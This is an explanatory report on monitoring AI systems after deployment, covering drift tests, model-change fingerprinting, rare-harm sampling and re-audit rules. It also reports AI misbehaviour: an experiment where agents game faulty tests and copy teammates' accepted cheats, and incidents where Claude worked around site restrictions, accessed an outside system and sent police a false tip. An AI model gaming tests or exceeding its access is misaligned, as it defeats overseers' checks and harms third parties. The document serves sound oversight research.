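Long conversations are riskier even if the safeguards do not weaken, simply because they offer more chances to fail. If each response is safe with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one unsafe response among $n$ is

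$$1-q^n$$

If $q$, the chance that a response doesn't fail, stays at 99%, the chance of at least one failure in 50 responses is 39%. OpenAI described a worse problem, in which $q$ itself falls as the conversation continues. To measure that fall, a tester has to compare responses to similar requests made early and late in a conversation, because a count of failures per conversation also rises with the number of responses.

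Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on a new set of difficult long conversations. The risk this implies depends on whether the figure measures whole conversations or single responses. A 95% rate would mean that one in 20 conversations went wrong if it measures conversations, but if it measures responses and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 responses would have a 64% chance of containing an unsafe one.

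The same post reports large improvements on other tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of acceptable responses rose from 77% for the previous GPT-5 model to 91% for the new one. For other mental health emergencies, it rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI had chosen examples likely to cause failures, so the low starting figures do not describe ordinary conversations. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

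OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports further progress in long conversations, where safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post does not give the starting rates, so the 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also began keeping short notes on serious warning signs so that ChatGPT could consider them in later chats. Each chat may look harmless by itself, so a test of one conversation at a time cannot measure risk that builds across chats.

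These measurements suggest that OpenAI's models have improved. They do not show how much safeguards still weaken over a conversation, because OpenAI used new tests and has warned that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

### An experiment with teams of agents

Developers usually test a model working alone, but companies increasingly use AI agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether agents cheat more after seeing other agents cheat. It studied released models in experiments, not incidents in a deployed product.

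Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models:

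| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's cheating rate was 44% when no cheating was visible, far above the 7% for agents working alone. A likely reason is a sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, adding that sentence raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68, even though none had seen any cheating.

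Agents may copy a cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. Vaid found evidence for both. When agents were told in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, even though the code was the same. The drop is evidence that agents treated acceptance as permission, but 68% is still high, which is evidence that they also copied the cheat because it worked. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

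The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already labelled as accepted.

The effect varied by model and by problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on another problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. Every task was a programming problem with tests that no honest solution could pass, and Vaid planted the original cheat in most of the experiments. The results therefore show that a model that rarely cheats alone may cheat more often in a team, but they do not show how often deployed teams cheat.

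### Actions that took months to discover

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) described cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in ways that nobody intended, such as submitting a sensitive form or working around a restriction. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July one model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

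A more serious incident went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside company's system during a security test in January 2026. Anthropic found out only in August. It had searched about 141,000 records of such tests for similar incidents, but had overlooked a set that included this one. It then used a simple filter to select 9.2 million of 481 million records for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious.

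These events show that complete records are not enough if nobody searches the right ones. They happened in evaluations and internal use, so they do not show how quickly Anthropic would notice the same behaviour in a customer's account. After the October report, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

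### Which failures could a better test have caught?

The times below run from the start of each problem to its correction or, for the false police tip, to the day Anthropic told the police.

| Case | Earlier checks | How it came to light | Time | Test that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Standard tests, expert trials, small user trial | Wider use | About 5 days | A sycophancy test before release |
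| Grok's instructions | Tests of the model and chatbot before the change | Public posts | 16 hours | A retest of the whole chatbot, with hostile threads |
| Faults on Claude's servers | Release tests of the models | User complaints | About a month | Frequent tests on the live servers |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | Internal tests, which showed a small loss | User complaints | 34 days | Probably none |
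| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Code reviews, software tests, staff use | User complaints | 15 days | A test of resumed sessions on the public version |
| Claude Code: shorter answers | Several weeks of internal tests | Broader tests after complaints | 4 days | The same broader tests before release |
| Long conversations | Standard safety tests | Experience in use | Unknown | Tests of long and linked conversations |
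| Teams of agents (experiment, not deployed) | Low rate of cheating alone | Controlled comparison | Not applicable | Tests in teams |
| False police tip (not a customer's use) | Not stated | Anthropic's investigation | 81 days | Tests on imitation websites |

The GPT-4o update is the clearest case of a preventable failure. OpenAI already knew sycophancy was a risk, its published principles discouraged it, and some testers had sensed a problem. Anthropic could also have prevented the loss of quality caused by instructing Claude Code to give shorter answers, because it found the loss as soon as it ran tests of a kind it already had. The test needed for Grok was fairly obvious, but xAI would have had to run it after a software change that nobody expected to affect Grok's instructions.

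The faults on Claude's servers arose after release, so no release test could have found them. Finding them required measuring the live service repeatedly, which a company can do by sending its own test questions through the same servers rather than waiting for customers to complain.

Testing was least able to replace real use where the company did not know what people wanted or how they would behave. Anthropic correctly predicted from its tests that less reasoning would make answers faster and slightly worse, but the tests could not show whether users would prefer the faster answers or the better ones. OpenAI could have tested long conversations about suicide before release, and can test them now, but it learned how much they mattered partly from its users.

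The right test for each failure is easy to name afterwards, but developers can't test every combination of settings, pauses and software versions before release. Claude Code, for example, lost its reasoning only after an hour's pause. The list also leaves out any failure that nobody noticed or that a company chose not to publish. xAI heard about Grok's posts within hours because they were public and shocking, but a model that gave a few people slightly worse advice while pleasing them could go unnoticed for much longer.

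## How can drift be detected when outcomes arrive late or never?

A lender may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, and a company that runs a chatbot may never learn whether the chatbot's advice helped. During the label delay, the time between a prediction and its true outcome, the people responsible for a system can monitor its inputs, its outputs and the equipment in between. Changes in these show up quickly, but many are harmless.

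### Inputs, outputs, operations and outcomes

| What people monitor | How soon | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as patients' ages | Immediately | New kinds of case, new equipment, missing or late data | A new relation between the same inputs and the outcome |
| Outputs, such as risk scores | Immediately | More or fewer alerts, a different spread of scores | Scores that stay the same while the real risk changes |
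| Operating signals, such as failed runs and overridden alerts | Within hours or days | Systems that have stopped working or that staff ignore | Wrong answers delivered on time |
| True outcomes | After the label delay, if ever | Loss of accuracy or calibration | Recent faults, rare harms, and outcomes that treatment has altered |

Lenders use the population stability index to monitor a model's outputs by comparing score bands over time. Operating signals, such as how often a model runs, are cruder but can expose faults that no test of accuracy would find. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built and runs more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly runs fell to zero for two of them. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of MR scan, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, a change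 to the technical infrastructure had cut the algorithm off. Counts can also be misleading. Use of a third algorithm jumped because one new user was opening its results by mistake.

There is little evidence on how well such monitoring works in practice. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources that described specific methods, but only nine reported testing or using the method in a clinic. They call the relation between indirect signals and actual performance highly unpredictable.

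An early outcome can sometimes replace a late one in monitoring. One source in that review suggests using deaths within five days to monitor a model that predicts deaths within 30 days. This works only while the relation between the early and late outcomes stays the same. If a new treatment delayed some deaths from day 3 to day 10, the model would appear to overstate the risk, even though just as many patients died within 30 days.

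### A test for changed distributions

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether this month's X-rays differ from those it used to approve a model. For a single number, such as age, it could compare the two periods with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which lenders use to compare defaulters with other borrowers. An image contains thousands of numbers, so researchers often use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead:

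1. Convert each case $x$ into a list of features, $\phi(x)$.
2. Average each feature over the $n$ old cases and over the $m$ new ones.
3. Calculate the squared distance between the two lists of averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(x'_j)\Big\|^2$$

4. Pool all the cases, shuffle them into two random groups of the original sizes, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this 999 times.
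5. If $b$ of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the $p$-value is $(1+b)/1000$.

The choice of features determines which changes the test can detect. Suppose every patient used to be 50, and now half are 30 and half are 70. The average age is still 50, so a test that used only age as a feature would miss the change. A test that also used age squared could detect it, because the average of age squared has risen from 2,500 to 2,900. MMD uses a mathematical shortcut called a kernel to compare a very large number of features at once. With a suitable kernel, the true distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

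### When input monitors and accuracy disagree

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) applied MMD to 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020. A model had scored each X-ray for 14 conditions. After COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, the model's average AUROC hardly changed, but a monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change in the data after a delay.

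That stable AUROC does not show that the model was safe to use in the pandemic. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so AUROC did not measure how well the model performed on it. Software extracted the "true" labels from radiologists' reports, and its accuracy may have changed too. Averaging over the 14 conditions also hid some changes in performance. In a separate experiment that changed the mix of hospital sites, scores for individual conditions changed more than the averages did.

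Kore and colleagues also altered the mix of patients artificially. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the combined monitor, but for patients over 65 it took 30% more. The monitor detected a 40% increase in men when each group had 4,000 images, but never came close to detecting it with 500. A small clinic might need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

Input monitors sometimes detect drift when accuracy has also fallen. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a drift test flagged sudden changes in the make of X-ray machine, the patients' ages and the hospital department, and AUROC fell each time.

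In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed that a drift alarm can correctly detect a change that is irrelevant to a model's outputs. They altered the internal numbers of two public X-ray classifiers, but only in ways that don't affect the result of each network's final layer. All 18 outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

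They then distorted X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring. The internal monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the distortions and the output monitor for 52%. But which measure best estimated the harm depended on how they defined it. The shift in average predicted probabilities was the best guide to how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) got worse, but the internal monitor was better at estimating the loss of AUROC, for which the shift was a poor guide.

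An internal monitor is also not always more sensitive than an output monitor. When Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs of two other networks, the internal monitor missed all six shifts and the output monitor caught the four largest. The monitors might rank differently in real hospitals, because the distortions were artificial and the main classifiers were mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. This limitation does not apply to the experiment with unchanged outputs, because its result follows from the algebra of the final layer.

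### Changed data and worse performance as separate hypotheses

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should test for changed data and for worse performance separately. With $P$ for the distribution of the data, $M$ for a performance measure and $\tau$ for the largest acceptable drop, the two starting assumptions are

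$$H_0^{\text{data}}:\;P_0=P_t\qquad\qquad H_0^{\text{performance}}:\;M_0-M_t\le\tau$$

With enough data, a hospital can reject the assumption that the data haven't changed because of a trivial difference, such as patients being a month older on average. It can reject the assumption about performance only with evidence that the drop exceeds a margin doctors consider important. Dolin and colleagues also propose testing whether errors have moved between groups of patients, since average accuracy may not change if a model improves for men and gets worse for women.

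They suggest testing performance only after a test of the data has found a change, which avoids collecting outcomes when nothing seems to have changed. This order is risky if the first test covers only inputs, because concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged. Their test for concept drift needs true outcomes, so it is also delayed when outcomes arrive late.

Passing the performance test can also be weak evidence that a model still works. Suppose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%, the acceptable drop is 5 points, and the hospital has 50 labelled cases from each period. A test at the 5% level for a drop of more than 5 points would miss this decline about five times in six. To get evidence that its model still works, the hospital has to assume that the drop is too large until the data show otherwise.

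### The cost of testing every day

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on a stable system one time in 20. A hospital that runs it daily should expect about 18 false alarms a year. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one within 30 days is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 79\%$$

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For a year of daily tests, a $p$-value would have to be below about 0.00014 to raise an alarm. A test with 999 shuffles can't produce a $p$-value below 0.001, so it would never raise an alarm, however much the data changed. The hospital would also have to decide in advance when to stop monitoring.

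Sequential tests avoid fixing the number of tests by accumulating evidence from one day to the next. One kind uses e-values, which work like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The score starts at 1, and each day's result multiplies it by a number that averages at most 1 if the system is stable. Such a score rarely becomes large. With $E_t$ for the score on day $t$, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ on a stable system is at most $\alpha$:

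$$\Pr\big(E_t\ge 1/\alpha\ \text{for some } t\big)\le\alpha$$

Raising an alarm when the score reaches 20 therefore keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, whether the monitoring lasts a week or ten years. One way to turn a $p$-value into a daily multiplier is $1/(2\sqrt p)$. A $p$-value of 0.5 multiplies the score by 0.71 and one of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5, so a single mildly unusual day changes little. Two consecutive days with $p$-values of 0.01 each multiply the score by 5, which takes it from 1 to 25 and raises an alarm.

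The drawback is a slower response to small changes. Multiplying the scores also requires each day's test to be valid whatever happened on earlier days. This requirement fails if the hospital compares every day with the same small baseline sample, because an unusual baseline will make all the $p$-values too low.

### A running chart

The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) also accumulates evidence, case by case, and suits small changes that persist. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used it to monitor how often two commercial tools reported findings on chest X-rays. Some of the authors work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform. The chart for one finding works like this:

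1. From baseline data, estimate the probability $p$ that the tool will report the finding for a patient of a given age and sex.
2. Choose a change to look for, such as a doubling of the odds, so that $R=2$.
3. Score each case, with $y=1$ if the tool reports the finding and $y=0$ if it does not:

$$W=y\ln R-\ln(1-p+Rp)$$

4. Add the score to the running total, which cannot fall below zero: $S_i=\max(0,\,S_{i-1}+W_i)$.
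5. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit $h$.

If $p$ is 10%, a reported finding adds 0.60 to the total and a case without one subtracts about 0.10. The results no, yes, no, yes and yes bring the total to 0, 0.60, 0.50, 1.10 and 1.70 in turn. On a stable system, the scores average −2.6 per 100 cases, so the total keeps falling back to zero. Once the odds have doubled, they average +3.1 per 100 cases, so the total climbs. *Online Meta-Recommendation of CUSUM Hyperparameters for Enhanced Drift Detection* explains that the last time the total stood at zero before an alarm gives an estimate of when the change began.

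A lower limit detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes this trade-off using the average run length, which is the average number of cases before an alarm, both with and without a real change. Unlike the test based on e-values, an ordinary CUSUM with a fixed limit will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable system.

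Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 stable series for each finding and set the alarm limit so that about 5% of them triggered a false alarm. That rate applies to a single chart. Ten findings with separate charts for increases and decreases make 20 charts, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. When many monitors run together, Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that control the expected share of alarms that are false.

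The charts showed few changes in the tools' outputs. An alarm would not have shown that a tool had got worse, because more reported findings can mean more disease. The study also lost half of its monitoring data, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the data from one of the two hospital groups too late.

### Fingerprints of served language models

Outsiders who monitor a language model can send the same request at intervals and compare the replies. The system picks the first token of each reply, a word or part of a word, according to the model's probabilities. If the probability of the most likely first token falls from 60% to 55%, an auditor who sees only the replies would need about 1,500 from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing. Some providers also disclose the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which let an auditor see the change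 directly, apart from some noise caused by the servers.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this. They send the single letter "x" several times in each period, ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the leading tokens. With $\bar a_j$ for the average log-probability of token $j$ in a period and $k$ for the number of tokens, the difference between two periods is

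$$S=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|\bar a_j^{(1)}-\bar a_j^{(2)}\big|$$

Shuffling the requests between the periods gives a $p$-value, as with MMD. In trials on five small open models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Running it every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for an older test that compares longer replies.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) hourly for more than four months. They compared each day with the next and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No public record confirmed what had happened. The team had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined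 to give details and two did not reply. At least one of the 37 was probably trivial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, disclosed log-probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed B3IT, which needs only the replies. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. If the model's internal scores for the two tokens differ by $\delta$, the leading token's probability compared with its rival is

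$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. In an exact tie, each token has a 50% chance. Suppose an update opens a gap of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's chance rises only to 50.2%. At 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a model that used to alternate between two replies now nearly always gives the same one.

B3IT finds border inputs by sending short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produce different replies. Exact ties between tokens should be extremely rare, but rounding and server noise make near-ties common enough that the team found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. B3IT then samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference. Each later check sends five prompts three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, all three replies to one prompt will match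 by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog in which the hosting company Together AI said it was redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a larger one. Hourly checks would cost an average of about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

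*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that samples more of a model's behaviour. It sends 800 short requests per check and combines the results over time with e-values. In hourly trials, the system detected a new model, new serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. After one alarm on a live service, the provider confirmed that it had moved to different hardware because a machine had failed. At another provider, nearly every check in November 2025 raised an alarm, so an alarm there showed little beyond constant instability.

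An alarm from any of these methods is a good reason to repeat an audit, but it is not evidence that the model has become less accurate or less safe. The absence of an alarm is only limited evidence that the system is still safe. Replies to the letter "x" may not reveal that safeguards have weakened in long conversations, and no fingerprint can reveal that people have started using an unchanged model for something riskier.

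### Counting rare harms

Detecting harm itself requires labelled interactions, and the number grows quickly as the harm becomes rarer. Suppose a chatbot causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 interactions and the rate doubles. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the company needs the following number of labelled interactions from each period:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}\approx\frac{7.85\times 0.0003}{0.0001^2}\approx 235{,}000$$

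Here $p_0$ is 0.0001 and $p_1$ is 0.0002. These interactions would contain, on average, about 24 harms in the first period and 47 in the second. At one minute per interaction, one person working full time would need about two years to label a single period. If the rate instead rose from 1% to 2%, about 2,300 interactions per period would be enough.

A filter can reduce labelling work by selecting suspicious interactions, as when Anthropic searched its test records for incidents. Suppose a filter flags 1% of interactions and catches 90% of the harms. The table shows the results for a million interactions.

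| | Before | Harm doubles | Harm doubles and the filter catches only 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harms | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Harms among the 10,000 flagged | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Harms among the 990,000 others | 10 | 20 | 110 |

If the filter keeps working, labelling about 2,600 flagged interactions per period is enough to detect the doubling. If it weakens, as it might when people find new ways to misuse the model, the flagged interactions look exactly as they did before, so the company also needs to label a random sample of unflagged ones. In 30,000 of these, it would expect 0.3 harms at first and 3.3 after the filter had weakened. Labelling both samples is still a lot of work, but far less than labelling 235,000 interactions.

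A sampling plan can also go out of date. Kore and colleagues give the example of a hospital that labels 90 men and 10 women each month because 90% of its patients are men. If women later become the majority of patients and the model does worse on women, the error rate in the monthly sample will stay the same while the real error rate rises. An input monitor would show that the plan needs changing. Dolin and colleagues discuss labelling the cases a model is least certain about. This can find errors quickly, but the error rate among those cases overstates the overall rate, and the method may miss errors the model makes with confidence.

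### Automated graders and human reviewers

A language model can grade 235,000 interactions cheaply, but small errors matter a great deal when harm is rare. If $r$ is the true rate of harm, $s$ the share of harms that the grader recognises and $f$ the share of harmless interactions that it wrongly marks as harmful, the reported rate is

$$sr+f(1-r)$$

Suppose $s$ is 95% and $f$ is 0.10%. With one harm per 10,000 interactions, the grader reports about 11 per 10,000, roughly ten of them false. The reported rate rises to 11.9 if the true rate doubles, but also if the chatbot stays the same and $f$ rises from 0.10% to 0.11%. A company that looked only at the reported rate couldn't tell whether its chatbot or its grader had changed.

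People could check the interactions that the grader marks as harmful, which would separate the two explanations. The company can also keep the grader on a fixed snapshot and regularly rerun it on interactions that people have already labelled. A fixed set can't show how the grader handles new kinds of conversation, so people also have to label some recent interactions. Software that extracts diagnoses from medical reports has the same problem. Kore and colleagues note that doctors write more negatively about obese patients, so an increase in such patients could make automatic labels less accurate.

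Human reviewers can drift too. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two hospital groups to accept or reject the tools' results on 18 X-rays per session, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the tools stayed stable at one hospital group and rose at the other. The researchers interpret the rise as a sign of automation bias, a growing tendency to defer to the machine, but the readers may instead have learned to interpret the tools' results better. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not compare the readers' decisions with true diagnoses. A hospital that measured accuracy by agreement would have recorded an improvement in either case.

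## Which changes require a new test or a new approval?

Rules on re-testing come in three kinds. The first requires a new test on a fixed schedule, usually once a year. The second requires one when the system changes. Under the third, the maker describes future changes in advance, and a regulator approves them together with the product.

A fixed audit date is easy to enforce because anyone can check when the last audit took place, but the system can change many times between audits. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months. At most two yearly audits would have fallen in that period, so at least eight of the ten versions would not have been audited. A rule triggered by changes could have covered all ten, if somebody had judged each change large enough to count. But it would not trigger an audit when the system stays the same and the world changes. Advance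 permission is quickest for the maker, but it works only for changes that somebody foresaw.

### Yearly audits of platforms and hiring tools

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks of their services, including their recommender systems, at least once a year and before they introduce a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

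The company is the first to judge what is critical. When X cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, it could have reordered many feeds, but it is debatable whether a new number in an old formula counts as a new function. The yearly audit checks whether the company has met its legal duties rather than running a fixed test of the feed, so consecutive audits may not show whether the recommendations have got better or worse.

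Under New York City's Local Law 144, whether a hiring tool needs a new audit depends only on the date of its last one. An employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law does not require a new audit if the vendor replaces the model a week after the audit. An employer that uses a language model through an alias, which the vendor can point to a newer model, could therefore lawfully rely on an audit of a model retired months ago.

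### Banks without a calendar

In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, US banking regulators told banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate material changes. The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 and dropped the yearly review, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

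The new guidance is not binding either. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, states in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

How closely a bank watches a model now depends on the model's materiality, meaning how much the bank relies on it and for what purpose. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a bank may need to do little more with an immaterial model than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

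No longer requiring a yearly review saves work on models that hardly matter, and reviewing a stable model every year often finds nothing. But lenders learn about defaults late, and the usual early warning, the population stability index, can miss a doubling of losses. A fixed date at least made somebody check the model when nothing seemed wrong. Banks can still choose to review models yearly, and many probably will.

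The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, but the regulators said in April that they would soon ask for information on how banks use them.

### Advance permission for medical updates

A US medical device maker generally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker skip this step for updates it can describe ahead of time. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how such a plan works, and the version reissued in August 2025 keeps the plan's three parts.

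1. The maker describes each planned change. The list should be short and specific. It says how often updates will come, whether a person or the software itself makes them, and whether every hospital gets the same version.
2. The maker writes a protocol for data, retraining and testing, with pass marks fixed in advance, and explains how users will learn of an update.
3. The maker assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests keep the risks under control.
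4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If problems with the plan remain, it may authorise the device alone once the maker withdraws the plan.
5. Before each update, the maker checks that the plan lists the change, and then follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the maker records the change and releases it without asking the FDA.
6. If the plan does not list the change, the ordinary rules apply. If the plan lists it but the maker cannot follow the protocol or the new version fails, the maker will probably need a new submission. Departing from the plan generally breaks federal law.

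The guidance is not binding, but the plans have a basis in statute. Suppose a tool flags collapsed lungs on X-rays, and its plan allows retraining on new X-rays as long as sensitivity is at least 92%.

| What happens | What follows |
|---|---|
| A retrained version reaches 94% and passes the other tests | The maker releases it and keeps a record |
| A retrained version reaches 91% | The maker cannot release it under the plan |
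| The maker wants to support a new kind of scanner that the plan omits | The maker checks whether the ordinary rules require a submission |
| The maker wants the tool to find pneumonia too | New submission, because the intended use changes |
| The maker wants to lower the pass mark to 90% | New submission, because changing a plan generally requires one |
| Patients change, and the old version falls to 85% | The plan does not apply, because nobody has modified the device |

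Change control plans can cover substantial changes to a product. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes the plan for Clarius OB AI, which measures a fetus on ultrasound images. The plan lists four changes, including one to the model's architecture. Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has already had an update under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. Its makers also had to confirm that it was non-inferior to the previous version in subgroups of patients.

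Many small updates can add up to a large change, and US law limits this somewhat. A company that seeks clearance by comparing its product with a device that has a change plan must use the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. A later version can serve as the comparison only after it has been through a new submission.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that only 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised over 1,500 AI devices, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) in *AEGIS*.

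### When the patients change and the device does not

The last row of the table is the weak point, and the FDA's other records do little to cover it. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse event reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. But under the reporting rules, a slow loss of accuracy is not an adverse event, so nobody has to report it. Recalls don't fill the gap either, because somebody has to notice a fault before a recall can start.

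Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US were all shifting oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use in 2026, and warns that the new duties will help only if somebody enforces and funds them.

In the US, much of this is still under consultation. In August, the FDA (2026) published a non-binding discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking how to monitor them once they are on the market. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper had drawn more than 500 comments by early November, with widely varying advice.

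The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires makers to monitor their devices in use, but Afdideh and colleagues stress that the EU has no equivalent of the US plan. The closest provision is Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems that keep learning in use. Under this article, a change that the maker foresaw and documented at the first assessment is not a "substantial modification", so it does not require a new assessment. It remains unclear which other changes count as substantial. These rules were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

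Stricter monitoring duties for all medical devices took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has agreed principles for adopting predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) on the US model, so more countries may adopt them.

### Rules that accept, review or reject an update

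The FDA leaves the pass marks to the maker. AEGIS is software that turns such marks into automatic decisions, and Afdideh and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts sepsis. After each retraining, AEGIS answers two separate questions: whether the new model may go into use, and whether the model already in use is still safe. For the new model, it applies these rules in order:

1. Reject the model if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
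2. Send it to clinicians for review if sensitivity is below 0.66 or specificity below 0.60, or if sensitivity is more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723.
3. Approve it on condition of closer monitoring if a drift score for the new data is between 0.30 and 0.70.
4. Otherwise approve it.

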